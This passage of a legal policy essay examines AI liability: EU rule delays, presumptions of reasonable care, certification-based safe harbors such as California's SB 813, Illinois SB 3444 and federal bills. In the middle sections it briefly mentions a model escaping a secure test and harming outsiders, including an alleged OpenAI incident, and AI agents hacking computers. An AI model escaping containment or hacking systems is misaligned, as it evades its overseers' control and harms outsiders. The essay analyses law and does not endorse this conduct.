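The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published a reference to any of them. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this status, and European bodies have been writing a separate standard on quality management. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but that May EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and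 Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, lists the agreement to delay among the pressures behind Colorado's repeal.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped injured people rather than companies. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, the court could have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims.

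The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

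Compliance does not create an equivalent presumption in the manufacturer's favor. Under Article 7, safety requirements are one of the circumstances a court considers when deciding whether a product was defective, and Article 11 includes no general defense of compliance. The closest defense covers a product that was defective because the law required it to be that way. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so following one would not ordinarily qualify. The result resembles US negligence law, where breaking a safety rule usually hurts a company's case more than following it helps.

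### Certainty for companies, or credit for paperwork

Industry argues first that presumptions give companies certainty, because a company can plan around a written standard more easily than around what a jury may think years later. A company also has more reason to pay for a safety program that reduces its legal risk. Small firms may gain the most, because they cannot afford lawyers to work out what reasonable care requires.

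But industry groups have opposed bills that contained presumptions. Washington's bill offered a presumption to companies that met its requirements, but CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, testified that the bill would create legal uncertainty, raise costs and harm small businesses. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026) would have created a presumption that an AI product was not defective if its developer had tested and audited it in line with "industry best practices," reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and disclosed them. TechNet (2026), which represents technology companies, said that this protection "does not go far enough." It pointed out that many AI applications have no established best practices, and that the bill did not specify how much evidence would rebut the presumption.

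TechNet's objection is good, and it weakens the argument from certainty. When nobody agrees on best practice, a presumption tied to it mostly replaces a dispute about whether the company was careful with one about whether it followed best practice. The trade groups also had a simpler reason to object. Both bills would have created new ways to sue, and a presumption that plaintiffs could rebut did not make up for that.

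The Maryland Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, criticized the same Maryland presumption from the other side of the debate. Its *2026 Written Testimony* (2026) supported the bill but asked legislators to strike the presumption. The testimony argued that a company could earn the presumption by following internal procedures "regardless of whether the product still harms users," and that people with little money would struggle to overcome it.

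The association also argued that manufacturers traditionally have to prove that their products are not unreasonably dangerous. This is overstated, because plaintiffs in most states must prove the defect, and HB 712 itself made plaintiffs prove a lack of reasonable care in design cases. The association's point about procedures is stronger, particularly for process standards such as the NIST AI RMF.

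Consumer advocates also worry about who enforces the law. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC regretted the loss of the duty of care, risk programs and impact assessments, and noted that individuals still could not sue companies under the new law. If only an attorney general can sue, and that office has limited staff, even a weak presumption may lead it to drop a difficult case.

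### Evidence from cybersecurity laws

US states have already tried this kind of incentive in cybersecurity. Since November 2018, Ohio has given businesses sued over data breaches an affirmative defense, which lawyers usually call a safe harbor. The business must show that it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 standards. Unlike Colorado's AI act, Ohio's defense applies in private suits and can defeat a claim that poor security caused the breach.

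Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws. Connecticut's law protects complying businesses only from punitive damages. In 2025 Texas adopted the same limited protection for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and let the smallest qualify with simple measures such as password policies and staff training. These simpler requirements address the small-firm argument more directly than a presumption that requires every company to follow the same long framework.

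No published study appears to show that these laws led more companies to adopt a framework or reduced breaches. Ohio legislators intended their law as an incentive, but that isn't evidence that it worked. Its effect would be hard to isolate because many businesses operate in several states, most do not publish which framework they follow, and insurers and large customers also push companies toward the same frameworks. A company that improves its security may also detect and report more breaches.

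Researchers have, however, measured the effects of other data security laws. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares states that adopted disclosure laws at different times and estimates that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about six percent. A similar comparison might work for the laws modeled on Ohio's. Until someone tries it, the claim that legal protection increases adoption of security standards is plausible but unproven, and the claim that it reduces harm has even less support.

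### A presumption in the invented example

Suppose a state presumed that any company that followed the NIST AI RMF had taken reasonable care, and applied that presumption in private suits. The company that skipped the test would offer its records to show that it had followed the framework, and might well succeed on that point.

The plaintiff would then try to rebut the presumption with the company's own file, which would show that the company knew the test was worth more than it cost. Plaintiffs already have to prove negligence, and in many courts a presumption stops applying once the other side offers enough evidence for a jury to reject what was presumed. With this file, the case would probably reach the jury much as it would have without the presumption.

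The presumption would matter more if the legislature also required "clear and convincing" evidence to rebut it. Jurors who thought it 60 percent likely that the company had been careless would find for the plaintiff under the ordinary standard, but for the company under the higher one.

It could also matter if the company had never estimated what the test would achieve. The plaintiff would then need an expert to reconstruct the figures, and might accept a low settlement rather than pay for one. The company would benefit both from following the framework and from not having looked closely at the risk.

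## Liability protection in return for certification or disclosure

A presumption of reasonable care still lets an injured person try to prove that the company was careless. Some recent proposals would go further and take away some or all of that person's right to sue if the AI developer lets an outside body check its safety work or publishes its safety measures. Supporters hope this protection will draw companies into oversight that legislatures have been slow to require.

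### Ball's private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the exchange in detail. A legislature would set up a commission to license private standards bodies that were technically and legally credible and independent of the AI industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use.

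A certified developer would get a safe harbor from tort claims (suits for injury or loss) over other people's misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to damage a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The safe harbor would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes would survive, as would claims over a developer's own use of its models. As an example of such use, Ball describes a model that escapes from a secure test and begins harming outsiders. California alleges that something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, so a certificate would not have protected the company from injury claims over that incident.

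Ball also suggests weaker versions. A legislature could limit the safe harbor to harm below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the threshold, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Or the legislature could replace the safe harbor with a presumption that covered every tort claim, though Ball expects some developers would then decide not to join.

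Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license. Every developer it had certified would then lose protection, so a careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the commission might hesitate to use this power if it meant exposing several leading companies to lawsuits because one of them had caused harm.

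### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, though the paper expresses Ball's own views. Fathom also sponsored SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that offered much broader protection from liability. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations in that version and independent verification organizations (IVOs) in later ones. If an AI system was certified when the injury occurred, the defendant would have had an affirmative defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. The defense would have covered the developer's carelessness as well as misuse by others.

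The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, illustrates the problem with this protection through a hypothetical company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Companies that deployed certified systems would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because not knowing about them would help the companies show that they had not caused harm intentionally.

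The committee also expected developers to do no more than certification required, and certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients. The attorney general could punish a bad certifier only by revoking its designation. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as certifiers, and that it was one of them. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, which addresses the concern about industry funding but not the concern about a sponsor creating a role for itself.

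Trial lawyers opposed the bill, as did industry groups whose members stood to gain from its liability shield. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had met a certifier's standards, and that injured people should not lose their rights if those standards were poor. The California Chamber of Commerce said terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and TechNet wanted the state to rely on established bodies such as ISO.

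McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, and by May 2025 the bill protected only developers. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That standard is easy to meet, and the company's file in the invented example would be more than enough.

In January 2026, McNerney rewrote SB 813 around a state commission that would set AI safety standards. The June version no longer included the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) says that California had no robust way to decide who could audit AI systems, or by what standards, so a liability shield that depended on those audits would have had little basis. The committee also added a clause on how much weight an audit should have in court. Amendments on August 24 then removed the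 commission, according to the Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from a software trade group that still opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) contains no immunity, defense or presumption. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop the requirements for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO). Companies do not have to hire an IVO. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on what the IVO finds.

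The law's only provision on injury suits makes an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Courts already apply nearly the same rule to compliance with standards. The provision refers only to whether an audit was performed, not to whether the system passed, which a jury would presumably also want to know.

The Business Software Alliance objected that companies would feel pressure to buy "voluntary" audits as protection against lawsuits. It asked legislators to specify that skipping an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The law partly meets this request, because it does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard," but a plaintiff may still mention a missing audit alongside other evidence. That seems fair, since juries can consider any other affordable precaution a company chose not to take.

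Other states have moved more cautiously. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due by November 1, 2026, of whether to license IVOs, and did not change liability. Connecticut's SB 5 includes a pilot program, and Ohio's HB 628 proposes an IVO system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted TechNet's objection that companies working in all these states could face conflicting ideas of best practice.

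### Illinois and the largest disasters

Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded developers of the most advanced AI models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would only have had to publish a safety plan, but the shield would not have covered disasters the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the protection extended to disasters in which AI helped someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

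Ball's threshold would reduce a developer's protection as the harm grew, whereas SB 3444 would have increased it. A developer whose carelessness killed one person could have faced an ordinary negligence suit, while one whose carelessness killed 100 could have avoided liability. The bill also had no way to enforce the safety plan, so a developer could have qualified for protection by publishing a weak one.

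OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444 and told reporters that the bill's approach reduced serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the liability shield and had said nothing about it when it backed the bill (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). This explanation is not very convincing, because the shield was the bill's most prominent feature.

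SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. Both companies endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed that month. SB 315 requires the largest developers to undergo annual outside audits, the kind of checking that liability protection was supposed to encourage.

### Proposals in Congress

The clearest proposed federal shield is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025. A developer that published specified information about its model would be immune from suits over mistakes that occur when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. The U.S. Senate text would also block such suits under state law, except for claims involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. NBC News reported that the bill gives no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct and does not cover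 self-driving vehicles.

Lummis reasoned that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give. That reasoning works when a doctor ignores an obvious error. But a doctor may check the product's answer carefully and still have no way to detect a mistake. The doctor is then not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient may recover nothing even if the developer was careless. The bill does not appear to have advanced since Lummis introduced it.

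Congress has since shifted toward holding developers responsible. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

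It is unclear from the reports whether an injured person could sue under this duty, or whether the override would apply to ordinary negligence claims. No text was public in mid-September, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

Anthropic wrote its own bill, which Politico published in October. It too would override some state laws, and safety advocates criticized it as weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called the wording of the override "not precise enough" and planned to rewrite it. The final wording matters for negligence because an override that reached judge-made law could block injury suits even if the bill didn't mention a safe harbor.

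The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, also uses IVOs, but it would require the largest developers to hire one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserve state powers in areas such as consumer protection. A developer might argue that a negligence verdict for failing to run a test imposes such a duty, so an explicit exception for injury suits would be useful. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

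Trahan later proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). She released it as a discussion draft on October 7. A week earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

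Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9, the president's AI task force told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. It did not offer protection from lawsuits in return. Eastland also reports that few precedents establish how careful developers must be or who pays when an agent causes harm. If the government relies on lawsuits instead of new rules, protecting companies from those lawsuits would remove its main remaining check on them.

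### Would a shield make disasters more likely?

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview with Munis. Weil objected that developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

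Even if the standard is strong, a liability shield removes the financial incentive that liability would otherwise give a developer to exceed it. A developer that knows about a danger the certifier missed could save money by not fixing it. Under ordinary negligence law, that knowledge would make the developer's inaction harder to defend.

Standards also lag behind the technology. Ball's certifiers would audit each developer annually, but Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly. A certificate could therefore protect a system that differs greatly from the one the certifiers audited. If judge-made law is the main control on the most advanced developers for now, as Ketan Ramakrishnan argues, broad liability protection would remove that control before legislators had replaced it.

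Another difficulty is that a developer can cause more damage than it is able to pay for, a problem Weil examined in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a one percent risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss to other people is $1 billion, so a $100 million precaution that eliminated the risk would be well worth buying. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is one percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, and it would save money by skipping the precaution.

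Liability is already too weak in this case, and a shield would reduce the developer's $20 million incentive to zero. Weil would instead strengthen liability by allowing courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct had also risked a much larger disaster, and by requiring developers to carry insurance. Even without a shield, this developer would not buy the precaution unless a regulator required it, so liability cannot be the only safeguard.

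Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards. Judges and juries without special expertise would set the first standards, in whatever cases reached them. One bad ruling could set back American developers in their competition with China. Most suits settle or are dismissed, so they give other companies little guidance. Ball also cites estimates that injured people receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with about 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury program.

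These weaknesses are real, but they do not justify giving injured people nothing. The vaccine program pays people who can no longer easily sue, whereas neither SB 813 nor SB 3444 would have created a fund for victims. A good certifier's standards can give jurors expert guidance without binding them, and California's new law treats an audit this way.

Ball's argument about misuse is stronger. Telephone companies are not liable when criminals use their lines for fraud, and power companies are not liable when customers misuse electricity. AI has so many uses that a developer could foresee almost any harm in general terms. Victims would also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models made by Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone deployed it harmfully, Anthropic would be the easiest target, whether or not it was most to blame.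 Fear of such suits could keep useful products off the market. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would be especially exposed because they often cannot monitor what users do.

Foreseeable harm alone does not make a developer negligent, because the plaintiff must still prove breach and causation. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries in the comparison are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their protection came with compulsory rules, while AI developers could decline to join Ball's scheme. The misuse argument may justify a narrow safe harbor for certified developers, particularly with an exception for gross negligence and a limit on the size of the harm, but it does not justify protecting a developer from liability for its own careless testing.

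Supporters also argue that private verifiers can update their methods faster than courts or legislatures can update the law. Fathom favors a market of competing verifiers whose licenses the government can revoke, and King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. They are probably right about speed, but that is a reason to use verifiers, not to protect developers from liability. Congress could make verification compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers, and still let injured people sue. Offering liability protection in return for verification is most attractive if legislators cannot pass a compulsory system and developers will not accept a voluntary one without a reward.

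### A full shield in the invented example

Suppose the company that skipped the $200,000 test were certified, and state law barred every injury claim against certified companies except for intentional misconduct. The company would show the judge its certificate and ask to end the case early, so a jury might never hear what was in the company's file. Knowing about a six percent risk is not the same as intending the injury, so the company would probably win, and the injured person would bear the $10 million loss.

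The shield would also weaken the company's financial reason to run the test before release. Without the shield, the $200,000 test would save the company an expected $500,000 in damages, assuming that injured people sued successfully and recovered their full losses. With it, the test would save nothing in damages. The company might still run the test to protect its reputation or because the certifier required it. If the certifier had not thought of the test, the law would give the company no financial reason to run it.

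Ball's narrower safe harbor would apply only if a customer's misuse had caused the injury, and the plaintiff could still use the file to argue that the company had been grossly negligent. SB 3444 would not have protected the company, because a single $10 million injury falls far below its thresholds. If the same decision had led to 100 deaths, the company could have claimed the bill's protection, and the plaintiffs would have had to prove that the company was reckless.
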